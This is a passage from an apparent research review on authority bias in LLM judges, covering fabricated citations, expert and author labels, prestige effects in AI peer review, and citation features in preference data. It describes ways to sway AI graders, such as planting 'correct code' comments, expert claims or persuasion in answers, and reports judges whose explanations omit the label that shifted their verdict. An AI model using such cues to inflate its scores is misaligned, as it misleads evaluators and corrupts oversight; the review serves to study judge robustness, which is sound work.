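The researchers attached authority statements to incorrect answers. In a sample from the paper, written for a different part of the study, a Harvard chemistry professor declares that a particular wrong option is correct. This is a more direct cue than a reference in brackets, because the authority endorses the answer. The judges had to choose between responses in preference pairs from four of the datasets that CALM had also used, and to pick the right option in exam questions with ten options each.

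The table shows the change in each judge's accuracy, in percentage points, after the researchers added the cue to a wrong answer. A negative number means the judge did worse.

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | Llama 3.3 70B | R1-70b (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs: Emerton | +3 | +13 | +2 | +5 |
| Preference pairs: Orca | +3 | +1 | 0 | +4 |
| Preference pairs: Py | −4 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
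| Preference pairs: Truthy | −3 | −1 | −4 | +4 |
| Exam: mathematics | −27 | −3 | −12 | −19 |
| Exam: chemistry | −31 | −13 | −20 | −2 |
| Exam: history | −18 | −17 | −17 | −32 |
| Exam: psychology | −12 | −12 | −6 | −26 |

On the preference pairs, the cue did little harm to any judge and sometimes helped. Wang and colleagues suggest that an expert citation may prompt a model to check the answer more thoroughly. However, GPT-4o had the largest gain, 14 points on the Emerton pairs, so such a gain doesn't require long reasoning. A judge that avoids authority statements would also gain accuracy here, because the cue was always attached to the wrong answer.

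On the exam questions, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost 11 points on average, while DeepSeek-V3 lost 22. R1's whole advantage came from mathematics and chemistry, where it got more than 90% of the questions right without the cue. In history and psychology, the two models started from similar accuracy and lost almost the same amount. This suggests that reasoning helped R1 work out the answer itself but did not otherwise protect it against a false authority.

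In the other pair, R1-70b lost 20 points on average and Llama 3.3 lost 14, which contradicts any general benefit from reasoning. GPT-4o lost only 6.5, less than either reasoning model. Reasoning can help a judge check a claim, but it can also lead the judge to accept a false one. In one chemistry case that Wang and colleagues examined, R1's written reasoning began with the correct judgement, then abandoned it in favour of the cited misinformation.

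These results need some caution because the study has no consistency rate. It averages three runs at temperature 0.7, a fairly random setting, and its tables suggest that the missing baseline matters. Without any cue, R1-70b's accuracy in mathematics was 57% in the authority experiment but 37% in the popularity experiment, a gap as large as the loss that the study attributes to authority. The experiments may have used different samples of questions, but in either case the smaller differences in the table mean little.

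Other recent papers add little about authority. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* found that judges that reasoned first were less biased, but it didn't analyse authority bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes authority among 12 biases and covers reward models as well as prompted judges. It concludes broadly that most judges have severe biases of many types, and that even strong ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet are highly susceptible to several. That conclusion doesn't show how authority compares with the other biases. The clearest result on newer judges is still the rerun by Lukassen and colleagues, in which five judges from 2026 moved sharply away from invented citations. This suggests that newer judges still respond to the cue, even if they no longer reward it.

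So the evidence doesn't show that reasoning generally shrinks the shift. Reasoning seems to help when the judge can solve the problem on its own, which is often impossible for the open-ended questions people use LLM judges for.

### Citations attached to single claims

The largest experiment on false citations is AuthorityBench, a benchmark by Khurana and colleagues that tests how models respond to claims rather than how they judge answers.

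The researchers started with 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine, half of them true. Many came from exam questions and took the form "The answer to [question] is [answer]", with a wrong option as the answer in the false versions. Each claim appeared with a real citation, with a fabricated one and, as a baseline, with none. The citations gave an author, a venue and a year but no title, and 40 templates varied their wording and position. The researchers ran three models on the full set and four on a balanced subset of 15,000.

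The outcome is the hallucination rate, the number of responses labelled as hallucinations divided by the number in which the model didn't refuse. The grader, the small open model Qwen3-8B, received each response with the correct label of the claim and information about the source, and returned "true" or "false" for hallucination. Refusals were below 2%.

For a true claim, a hallucination would mainly be a response that denies the claim. But a response can also accept the claim and then add something false, such as invented details about the source, and a single yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish between the two. Two researchers labelled 1,500 responses by hand and agreed on 90.7% of them, which shows that people can apply the label fairly consistently.

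The table gives the rates for true claims and the direction of the change for false ones.

| Model | True claims, no citation | True claims, fabricated citation | Reported rise | False claims, fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% | 22.3 points | Rate falls |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | 19.6 points | Rate falls |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | 15.0 points | Rate falls |
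| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | 10.2 points | Rate rises |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% | 3.8 points | Rate rises |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% | 3.7 points | Rate rises |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | 3.2 points | No clear change |

(For Llama, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3, the reported rise is slightly smaller than the difference between the two rates, perhaps because the paper took some baselines from the full dataset.)

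The rises of 3 to 22 points are real, but they don't obviously show deference to authority. All seven models did worse on true claims when a citation supported them, whereas a model that trusted citations should have been more likely to accept those claims. Llama, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku also did up to 14 points better on false claims that came with a fabricated citation. We would expect this pattern from models that become more suspicious of any claim with a citation.

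Khurana and colleagues say that citations may trigger extra scrutiny of false claims, but they treat the errors on true claims as a failure under "authority pressure". For these three models, suspicion seems to be a simpler explanation of both results, but it doesn't explain why the Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini got worse on both kinds of claim. FalseCite, an older and smaller benchmark, couldn't have revealed this difference because it contained only false claims.

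The paper also describes true claims with fabricated citations as the worst condition for every model, but its baselines contradict this for Gemma 3 and DeepSeek V3.2. Gemma 3 hallucinated on 42.2% of false claims with no citation, compared with 24.1% of true claims with fabricated citations. DeepSeek V3.2 shows a smaller gap in the same direction.

Whether a citation is fabricated appears to matter less than whether one is present. Real citations also raised the rate on true claims in six of the seven models, by as much as 15.6 points for GPT 5.4 mini, compared with 19.6 for fabricated ones. However, "real" means only that the publication exists. Half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, and the general knowledge claims carried real citations from the other three fields. Many of the real citations therefore did not support the claim, and the experiment provides little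 evidence about how models treat sources that do.

The prestige of the cited venue made almost no difference. The researchers sorted 480 venues into four tiers, and within each model the rates for the tiers differed by 0.5 to 3.7 points, with no steady rise or fall from lowest to highest. An invented article in an obscure journal had about the same effect as one in *Nature*. The regional origin of the author's surname also made little difference, and the year of publication had at most a small effect.

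The citation's wording mattered more. Opening the prompt with "According to" and the source was among the two most harmful formats for five of the seven models, while giving only a name and a year was the least harmful for six. In most comparisons, citations from a different field than the claim were more disruptive than those from the same field. For legal claims, DeepSeek V3.2 hallucinated 7% of the time with a legal citation and 36% with one from another field. This fits the suggestion that poor relevance lowered the scores on Arena-Hard-Auto.

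We should be careful about applying these results to LLM judges. A model that assesses a claim only has to decide whether the claim is true. A fake reference doesn't make a true claim false, so rejecting the claim because of the reference is a mistake. A judge has to grade the whole answer, including the reference, and often has to compare it with another answer on several qualities, so marking an answer down for a fabricated source can be correct.

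A judge's verdict may also change more easily than a verdict on a claim. A judge comparing two acceptable answers may switch between them because of a small cue, without reassessing any fact, whereas a model assessing a claim has to move from accepting it to denying it. AuthorityBench therefore doesn't show how many of a judge's verdicts a fake citation would change. At most, it gives some reason to expect that judges will react more to a citation's format than to the journal's reputation, which would need to be tested on judges directly.

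### Effect sizes side by side

Very few of these figures measure the same thing. The last column of the table shows which comparisons seem reasonable.

| Experiment | Measure | Result | What it can be compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues: one invented citation, six judges from 2024 | Robustness rate, and changes beyond the judge's own inconsistency | 0.66 to 0.87; 1 to 24 points | The robustness rates in the rerun, for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
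| Lukassen and colleagues: invented citation on the worse answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | Robustness rate, and change in how often the judge chose the worse answer | 0.84 for both; +12 and −13 points | Robustness rates with those of the original test |
| Lukassen and colleagues: invented citation on the worse answer, five judges from 2026 | Change in the median judge's accuracy | +22 points | Roughly with the preference pairs below, which used a different cue |
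| Wang and colleagues: authority statement on the wrong answer, preference pairs | Change in accuracy | −4 to +14 points | Roughly with the row above |
| Wang and colleagues: authority statement on a wrong option, exam questions | Change in accuracy | −32 to +1 points | Only other exam results in the same study, with no correction for inconsistency |
| Feuer and colleagues: several references added to each answer, GPT-4o-mini | Relative change in benchmark score | −48% and −49% | Only other losses in the same paper, and loosely, since the answers came from a different model |
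| Khurana and colleagues: fabricated citation on a true claim, seven models | Change in hallucination rate | +3 to +22 points | None of the figures for judges |

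## Claims that the author is an expert

A search tool hardly helps a judge check a claim such as "I am a cardiologist", because the claim, unlike a citation, usually gives the judge nothing to look up. In some experiments, the evaluator adds a label such as "written by a human expert" to the judge's prompt, and in others the claim is part of the answer. A judge may have some reason to trust the evaluator's label, but a claim in the answer comes from someone who wants a higher score.

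### Labels that name the source

*The Silent Judge* is the main test of author labels. It used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better text in each pair. A sentence in the prompt attributed each text to a human author, a human expert in the field, an LLM or an unknown source. People had written all the texts, so the LLM label was always false.

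The table gives the verdict shift rates, in percentage points towards the first-named label.

| Labels compared | GPT-4o, ELI5 | Gemini, ELI5 | GPT-4o, LitBench | Gemini, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert over Unknown | +18 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Human over Unknown | +7 | +3 | +14 | +6 |
| Human over LLM | +4 | +6 | +16 | +22 |
| LLM over Unknown | +4 | +5 | +4 | +5 |

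The paper concludes that judges prefer Expert to Human, Human to LLM, and LLM to Unknown. Every shift fits this order, but the evidence for some steps is weak. No judge compared Expert with Human directly, so ranking Expert above Human depends on 18 being larger than 7 for one judge on one dataset. Ranking LLM above Unknown depends on net changes of four or five pairs in a hundred. Even if every changed verdict in one of those tests had gone the same way, chance could still explain the result. The preference for Human over LLM on stories is much clearer.

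The labels also seem to have changed how Gemini treated the order of the stories, as well as how it treated their authors, an effect the paper doesn't discuss. Averaged over both arrangements, Gemini chose the first story about 82% of the time when the labels were Human and Unknown, but only about 56% of the time when they were LLM and Unknown, even though the stories were the same. If each label only helped or hurt the text it described, these averages should be similar, but the 26-point gap between them is larger than any shift in the table.

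Expertise wasn't the strongest cue on ELI5 either. GPT-4o's preference shifted by 30 points towards answers labelled as written in 2025 rather than 1950.

### Explanations that leave the label out

The judges gave a brief reason for each verdict, citing qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness but never the labels. In the Expert and Unknown test, swapping the labels changed at least 18 verdicts, so at least 18 times the judges explained opposite choices between the same two answers without mentioning the only thing that had changed.

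This shows that a developer can't rule out the influence of a label by reading a judge's explanations. But many verdicts stayed the same when the labels were exchanged, and in those cases there may have been no influence to report. According to the paper, a faithful judge should rarely shift its verdicts and often mention the label, but a judge that ignored labels would have no reason to mention them. A better measure would be how often a judge mentions the label when its verdict changes.

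An explanation that doesn't mention the expert label also isn't evidence of concealment. The prompt's instructions were to consider correctness and clarity and to explain briefly why the chosen response was better, which doesn't invite comments about authorship. The label may also have affected how clear the judges found the response, in which case the explanation would describe their assessment accurately but leave out part of its cause.

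### Expert programmers

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) put the claim of expertise inside the answer. They collected 200 beginner-level contest problems for each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution to each problem. They removed all existing comments, added one at the top of each program, and asked six judges whether the program was correct.

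Moon and colleagues used ten templates for the expert comments, including one stating that an expert developer produced the code and guarantees a correct solution. They also tested the bare comment "correct code" and comments that a beginner had written the program. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of programs each judge called correct, averaged over the five languages and over correct and incorrect programs.

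| Judge | Expert comment | "Correct code" | Beginner comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.7 | +8.7 | −5.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.8 | +9.5 | −9.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.7 | +9.1 | −3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −1.0 | +16.5 | −9.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.6 | +24.7 | −1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.6 | +28.9 | −4.1 |

The expert comment had very little effect, and two of the six judges became slightly stricter. The paper's introduction says authoritative statements typically have a pronounced positive effect, but these figures don't support that. The results section describes the judges more cautiously, as "relatively robust" to authority.

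The small effect is surprising because the expert templates also include a claim that the code is correct. The words "correct code" alone moved verdicts by 9 to 29 points. Perhaps the judges treated those two words as a label from someone who had tested the program, and the longer comments as advertising. The experiment can't confirm this, since it has no comment with a credential but no claim of correctness.

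*Bias in the Loop* found much larger shifts when notes were added to the judge's prompt. Its judges compared a working answer with a faulty one for code writing, code repair and test writing. One note said that the first assistant followed a standard expert handbook and the second took a "non-canonical approach". This note gives authority to the method more than to the author. The table shows the judges' accuracy without and with the note.

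| Judge and task | Right answer has the note | Wrong answer has the note |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, writing code | 61% → 78% | 44% → 24% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, repairing code | 67% → 83% | 49% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, writing tests | 62% → 82% | 38% → 20% |
| Qwen3-4B, writing code | 68% → 72% | 75% → 72% |
| Qwen3-4B, repairing code | 74% → 79% | 80% → 73% |
| Qwen3-4B, writing tests | 58% → 50% | 71% → 68% |

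With the note in place, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first answer on the code-writing task 78% of the time when that answer was right and 76% when it was wrong, so the code itself barely affected its choice. But this judge was already close to guessing without the note, when its accuracy averaged 53% over the two positions. Qwen3-4B was more accurate, and the note changed its choices much less on the two code tasks. This suggests that an authority note has the most influence when a judge can't assess the answer itself. The comparison is imperfect because the general-purpose Qwen judge returned a usable verdict on only about 44% of inputs.

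Another note attributed the first answer to a well-known model and the second to an anonymous system. It moved Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's accuracy on the two code tasks by 5 to 7 points in the expected directions. Its effect on Qwen3-4B was mixed.

The paper also reports results for a GPT judge, but only when the notes are on the right answer. For both notes and all three tasks, the GPT judge's overall changes in accuracy match Qwen3-4B's to two decimal places. Two different models would almost never produce this match, so the GPT figures shouldn't count as separate evidence unless the match is explained.

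Judges may give more weight to a claim in the evaluator's prompt than to one in the answer, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this, including their judges, their wording and whether the judge compared two answers or assessed one. A direct test would compare the effect of the same sentence in the prompt and in the answer.

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) provides some evidence that claims inside answers can influence LLM judges. It adds seven kinds of persuasion to solutions to mathematics problems, including appeals to authority and identity, and finds a substantial overall effect on judges. That result also covers flattery and appeals for pity, so it doesn't show how much claimed expertise contributes.

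### Names and universities in peer review

Academic reviewing is a more realistic test because manuscripts often carry their authors' names and institutions. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth et al., 2025) gave nine models 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Half had been accepted. Each prompt contained the full paper and one invented author, and the researchers changed one detail about the author at a time.

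Changing the university left most pairs of ratings tied. When the ratings differed, all nine models favoured the higher-ranked university more often. The size of the preference varied a good deal between models. On accepted papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the higher-ranked university a better rating in 25% of comparisons and a worse one in 7%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 1.7% and 1.1%.

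Direct signs of an author's record generally had larger effects. An author with 100 publications at leading venues received a higher rating than one with none in roughly 20% to 50% of comparisons, and the reverse was rare. Senior researchers also did better than undergraduates, and on accepted papers four of the models favoured them in more than a quarter of comparisons.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated a "soft" rating, which averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each. On this measure, Ministral 8B favoured the higher-ranked university in 69% of comparisons on accepted papers, up from 4% with whole-number ratings. They suggest that post-training hides a strong underlying bias, but rounding could also explain the difference. Soft ratings have two decimal places, so a gap of 0.01 counts as a win where whole-number ratings would be tied. The 69%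 figure therefore shows how consistently the model favoured the higher-ranked university, but not by how much.

Some of these reviews mentioned the institution. One read, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign" (Carnegie Mellon University). Another mentioned the University of Lagos as a possible sign of limited resources. So judges sometimes mention authority cues in their explanations, and a full review gives them more room to do so than a one-line reason does.

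Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, measured the size of the effect in one model, GPT-4o-mini. The model acted as editor and reviewer for ten papers from PNAS. The researchers replaced the real authors with invented ones at Harvard, Stanford or one of two less prestigious public universities nearby. They collected about 80,000 responses to each of five prompts.

A less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%, or at most about a point on a 100-point scale. The editor's penalty appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences and remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The reviewer recommended rejection 0.5 percentage points more often, from a base of 6.7%, but this was barely significant. The effect on the editor's rejections was negligible.

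Naming an author raised the editor's score by about 1.3% compared with an anonymous manuscript. Authors at less prestigious universities therefore seem to have done about as well as anonymous ones, and were at a disadvantage mostly relative to authors at Harvard and Stanford.

The large number of responses makes these estimates precise for the ten papers but not for papers in general. All ten had passed peer review at a selective journal, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for borderline manuscripts, which seems plausible but has not been tested.

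### Systems that answer questions

Two studies of retrieval systems, which give a model documents to use in its answer, provide supporting evidence. *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that six models tended to favour information from the user over conflicting information from a database, even when the user was wrong. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) found that telling three models who had written each source document changed the quality of their source attributions by 3% to 18%, and that the models could show a bias towards documents labelled as human-written.

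These models answered questions and did not grade anything, so neither study shows that a judge would give a higher score to an answer whose author claims expertise. The second result fits the preference for the Human label in *The Silent Judge*. The first is less relevant, since a model may favour what the user says simply because it has learned to go along with users.

### What an unverifiable credential is worth

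A true and relevant credential, like an unchecked citation, can be some evidence that an answer is right. For example, a pharmacist is more likely than most people to know a safe dose.

*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026), a different benchmark from the one by Khurana and colleagues, provides some support for using authority. Models answered 120 yes-or-no questions with ten web pages for each, and their answers were considerably more accurate when pages were selected by the authority of their source. In a separate test, models ranked web domains by authority from their names alone. The best model's rankings correlated at about 0.75 with PageRank, which measures how much important pages link to a site. Adding text from the pages generally made the rankings worse.

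So models have some information about the standing of familiar, named sources, even if PageRank measures prominence more than accuracy. But in the question-answering test, the search engine supplied the addresses, so a page could not pass as the Mayo Clinic just by including that name in its text, whereas an answer can include any claim about its author, true or false.

Suppose that experts are right 90% of the time on some set of questions and everyone else is right 60% of the time. If only experts claim expertise, an answer that comes with the claim has a 90% chance of being right. If only one in five people who make the claim is an expert, the chance falls to 66%. A judge that treats every claim as true would overestimate that chance by 24 percentage points. Once people learn that claiming expertise raises scores, more non-experts will do it, which will make the claim even weaker evidence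 that an answer is right.

A judge that sees only the text can't tell from the claim itself whether the author is an expert, because "I am a pharmacist" reads the same whether or not it is true. Naming a real pharmacist helps little, since the judge may recognise the name but can't verify that this person wrote the answer.

The rest of the answer can help a judge decide whether the claim of expertise is true, since a beginner's mistake makes it less likely and careful reasoning makes it more likely. But the judge should already be scoring the mistake or the reasoning, so raising the score again for the credential would count the same evidence twice. The credential adds information only about things the judge can't assess from the answer, and on those points the judge has little way to test the credential either.

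Howell and colleagues make a stronger argument against giving credit for prestige. Every author in their experiment had the same manuscript, so they argue that the university carried no information about the work and that any effect was bias. But the reviewer can't know this, just as it can't know that citations were attached at random. It also can't confirm that a manuscript's authors ran their experiments as described, and affiliation might be weak evidence that they did.

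That defence works only if the model represents universities accurately. Howell and colleagues asked a related model, GPT-4.1 nano, to invent CVs for the same authors. The CVs listed tenure far more often for authors at prestigious universities, although tenure is more common at less research-intensive ones.

A claim to be a beginner is more credible than a claim to be an expert, because an author who wants a high score has little reason to make it falsely. This could partly justify the larger response to beginner comments in the experiment by Moon and colleagues, although those comments also warned that the code might fail. But the claim doesn't justify rejecting a correct program that the judge could have checked line by line.

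When a language model wrote the answer, as in most benchmarks and much of post-training, any claim of professional experience is false, so it deserves no credit and may deserve a penalty for inaccuracy. Credentials are difficult to handle mainly when judges grade human work. A journal or employer can then verify the author's identity separately and decide whether it should count, so the judge doesn't have to infer it from the text.

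## Citations in real preference data

In the experiments so far, researchers added the authority cue themselves. In ordinary preference data, a model chose the citations while answering a question, and the people who voted weren't taking part in a test of citations. These votes can show which citation features winning answers tend to have, and whether people and LLM judges favour the same features. But unlike a matched test, they can't rule out that an answer with more sources was also better in other ways.

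### Two sets of expert votes

Hou and colleagues searched widely for datasets in which both answers in a pair contain citations and a person clearly preferred one answer. They found only two.

The larger one comes from SciArena, a website where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature, read two answers and vote. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started with 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. The site gives both models the same 30 extracts from papers and strips bold type and bullet points from the answers, which removes some of the usual differences between them. Hou and colleagues used 12,249 of the votes, covering 23 models, and left out ties and pairs in which the voter rejected both answers.

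The smaller set contains 169 pairs, each comparing an answer from GPT-4.1 mini with one from Gemini 2.5 Flash. It comes from *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which drew questions from survey articles in 75 fields and had 31 PhD-level annotators assess a sample of the material.

Hou and colleagues then gave the same pairs to four open-weight judges: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B and Skywork-Critic-70B, the only one trained specifically for judging. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Only the annotators could open the cited sources, and we don't know how often they did.

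### What the regression estimates

For each pair, Hou and colleagues calculated how much the two answers differed on several features, then fitted a regression that predicts the winner from those differences:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₁ × (difference in variety) + β₂ × (difference in count) + … + group adjustments

P is the probability that the first answer wins, and each β measures how strongly one feature is associated with winning when the other features are held fixed.

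SciArena's data is analyzed with a mixed-effects regression, which estimates a separate adjustment for each model and for combinations of models and question types or subject areas. Without these adjustments, a strong model that cites many sources would make citing look valuable, even if its answers won for other reasons. The regression also lets the weight of some features vary between groups. As a check, Hou and colleagues ranked the models by their adjustments in the human data, and the ranking correlated at 0.92 with SciArena's leaderboard.

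The regression has up to four citation features. Count is the number of citations in the answer. Age is the average age of the cited works. Mismatch, which applies only to ResearchQA, counts the clerical errors in which the numbered citations and the reference list don't match. Variety is the entropy of the citations,

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four sources twice each has a variety of 2 bits. If five of its eight citations go to one source and the other three sources get one each, variety falls to about 1.55 bits.

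Two further features control for the rest of the answer: its length and how much of its content is missing from the other answer.

### Variety and count on SciArena

The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning rises or falls when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks estimates whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| SciArena | People | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
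|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of sources | +1.8* | +7.5* | +5.2* | +6.2* | +7.0* |
| Number of citations | −3.5* | −2.1* | +1.4 | −0.4 | −12.8* |
| Age of sources | +0.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Length | −1.2 | +10.1* | +11.1* | +9.4* | 0.0 |
| Unique content | +4.2* | +11.3* | +13.5* | +18.0* | +9.2* |

Both people and LLM judges favoured answers with more varied sources. The effect for people was small and barely significant (interval 0.06 to 3.5 points), while the effects for the judges were three to four times as large.

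This doesn't necessarily mean that citations influence judges more than they influence people. Human votes are noisy: a second expert agreed with the first on 82% of the SciArena pairs that Zhao and colleagues rechecked. This noise shrinks every effect in a regression, so it is safer to compare effects within a column. For people, variety mattered about 40% as much as unique content. The figure is similar for Gemma (38%) and Qwen (34%) but higher for Llama (66%) and Skywork (77%).

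The negative effect of count seems to largely reflect repeated citations. The regression holds variety fixed, so it compares answers that spread their citations equally widely but differ in how many they have. For example, citing four sources four times each gives the same variety as citing them twice each, but double the count. The result therefore doesn't show that people prefer fewer citations in general.

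Citing more sources usually increases both the number and the variety of an answer's citations. A rough estimate, made by adding the two effects, is that an answer would lose about 2 points with people and about 6 with Skywork if both rose by one standard deviation, but gain 5 to 7 with Llama, Gemma and Qwen. So three of the four judges would probably reward a longer list of different sources, while people would not.

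Skywork's loss of 12.8 points for a higher citation count is the largest citation effect on SciArena, and is larger than Skywork's response to unique content. Skywork was also the only judge that did not favour longer answers. Its training may have led it to penalise padding, including repeated citations, but the data can't confirm this.

Changing the prompt had little effect on the verdicts. When Hou and colleagues told the judges to ignore length, 97% to 99% of verdicts stayed the same, and 84% to 95% stayed the same when they asked the judges to reason step by step first.

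### Mismatched reference lists on ResearchQA

ResearchQA answers mostly use numbered citations with a reference list at the end. The table shows the same kind of estimates as before.

| ResearchQA | People | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of sources | +11.7* | +7.8* | +8.8* | +4.4 | +0.3 |
| Number of citations | −6.5* | +0.7 | +1.5 | −0.7 | −2.3 |
| Mismatches | −10.1* | +0.1 | −2.3 | +0.4 | +1.2 |
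| Length | +21.4* | +9.1* | +11.2* | +5.9* | +2.0 |
| Unique content | −0.2 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +7.2* | +0.7 |

People again favoured variety in citations and disfavoured a higher number of them. They also penalised mismatches between the text and the reference list by about 10 points per standard deviation. No LLM judge penalised them to a comparable degree. Lack of access to the sources can't explain the difference, because these errors are visible in the answer itself.

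These estimates are imprecise, though, because they come from only 169 pairs. The interval for mismatches runs from −17.0 to −3.2 points for humans and from −6.0 to +1.3 for Gemma, so Gemma may well apply a modest penalty that the sample is too small to detect. The judges' intervals may also be too narrow, because their regression treats the two orders of each pair as separate observations.

A more serious problem is that the ResearchQA regression does not adjust for which model wrote each answer. If one of the two models wrote longer answers with fewer mismatches, and people preferred that model for other reasons, the regression would attribute the preference to both features. This could explain part of the 21-point effect of length, which does not appear in the human votes on SciArena. It could also inflate the penalty for mismatches.

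Other evidence shows that people and models disagree about which answers are good and which sentences need a source. On ResearchQA, experts agreed with each other 84% of the time, while Yifei and colleagues found that judges giving a direct preference agreed with the experts only 71% of the time. On a SciArena test set of 2,000 pairs, the best judge, OpenAI's o3, matched the human choice 65% of the time. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) found that all but one of their models were substantially more likely than people to pick sentences that Wikipedia editors had tagged "Citation needed".

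### Damaging the reference list

The regressions can't show whether a judge responds to a citation being correct. To get closer to this question, Hou and colleagues ran an experiment on the ResearchQA pairs. They picked one answer from each pair at random and damaged its reference list, leaving the text and the numbered citations unchanged. They did this in four ways:

- **Future years.** They replaced every publication year with one that hasn't happened yet.
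- **Wrong past years.** They replaced every year with a random incorrect one from the past.
- **Shuffled titles.** They scrambled the order of the words within each title.
- **Swapped links.** They moved the web addresses around the list, so that titles no longer had their own links.

(Hou and colleagues left the age of sources out of the ResearchQA regression because the citations lack dates. Presumably this refers to the numbered citations in the text, while entries in the list do give years.)

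Shuffled titles and both kinds of altered year lowered the preference for the damaged answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points, depending on the judge and the damage. Each of these drops was clearly significant for all four judges. Swapped links lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was significant only for Gemma and Skywork. The swapped-link test used the 126 pairs in which the chosen answer had at least two references.

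Unlike the regressions, this is a matched test, so the damage caused the falls. Among pairs in which the chosen answer had originally won in both orders, the judge also picked the other answer in at least one order 37% to 67% of the time with wrong past years, and 36% to 46% of the time with shuffled titles. These percentages may overstate the effect, because an answer that won both times can only do worse, so any random change is counted as an effect of the damage. The average falls don't have this problem.

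The judges clearly read the reference lists, but they may not have recognised which citations were false. A scrambled title is visibly broken, so a judge can mark it down without any information about the paper.

The altered years are more informative. Every judge penalises wrong past years more than future ones, by 2.7 to 9.2 points. A judge that checks validity should penalise future years at least as much, because a paper dated several years in the future can't exist, whereas a wrong past year usually looks ordinary.

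A judge may not know today's date, which would make future years harder to recognise as impossible. It may also treat a source with a future date as new and one with a random past date as out of date. The SciArena regression showed no significant effect of age, but about 80% of the citations there are from after 2019, so it provides little evidence about much older dates. The judges may have really checked validity by remembering the correct years of some well-known papers, but that doesn't explain why the impossible years did less harm.

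The penalties also weren't in proportion to the harm to a reader. A wrong year is a small mistake if the title and link still lead to the right paper. A swapped link takes the reader to the wrong paper, but a judge that can't follow links is unlikely to notice. So the judges mostly penalised damage visible in the text.

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't establish how much judges rely on validity. Adding a harmless edit, such as a different date format, would show how much of the penalty comes from changing the list at all. Replacing a genuine entry with a well-formed invented one would test whether a judge notices fabrication that looks normal, which none of the four kinds of damage tests.

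The experiment also makes it more puzzling that the regression showed no penalty for mismatches, because judges that react to a wrong year might be expected to notice a missing entry. However, the experiment damaged the whole list, while mismatches occurred in only a minority of answers, so the regression may have been too weak to detect their effect. Or judges may look at each entry but rarely compare the list with the text.

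### Votes from the general public

A larger and less specialised set of human votes seems to contradict the results on citation count. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from models with web search. Anyone could take part, the questions ranged from market analysis to shopping, and users could click on the citations in each answer.

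Users tended to vote for answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model compare each claim with the web page cited for it. Votes rose almost as much with the number of irrelevant citations as with the number of supporting ones. The irrelevant citations included some whose page was only loosely related to the claim and some whose claim went slightly beyond what the page said.

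Zhao and colleagues ran a similar analysis on SciArena, using a model to label the citations in 3,000 votes. The table compares the regression coefficients. In an otherwise even contest, one more unit of a feature with a coefficient of 0.2 raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. With a coefficient of 0.04, the chance rises to 51%.

| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
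| Number of citations | +0.209 | +0.039 |
| Supporting citations | +0.29 | +0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | +0.27 | −0.154 (combined with contradicting) |
| Contradicting citations | No significant effect | (see above) |
| Length | +0.334 | +0.141 |

SciArena voters favoured supporting citations and disfavoured the rest, while Search Arena users made almost no distinction between supporting and irrelevant ones.

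### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because their regressions hold different things fixed. Even on SciArena, Zhao and colleagues found a small positive coefficient for citation count, while Hou and colleagues found a negative effect. The two analyses used different samples of votes, but the results more likely differ because Hou and colleagues separated count from variety. A plain count rises whenever an answer cites a new source, so its coefficient also includes the benefit of variety. Miroyan and colleagues also used a plain count, so their positive result doesn't directly contradict the penalty for repeated citations.

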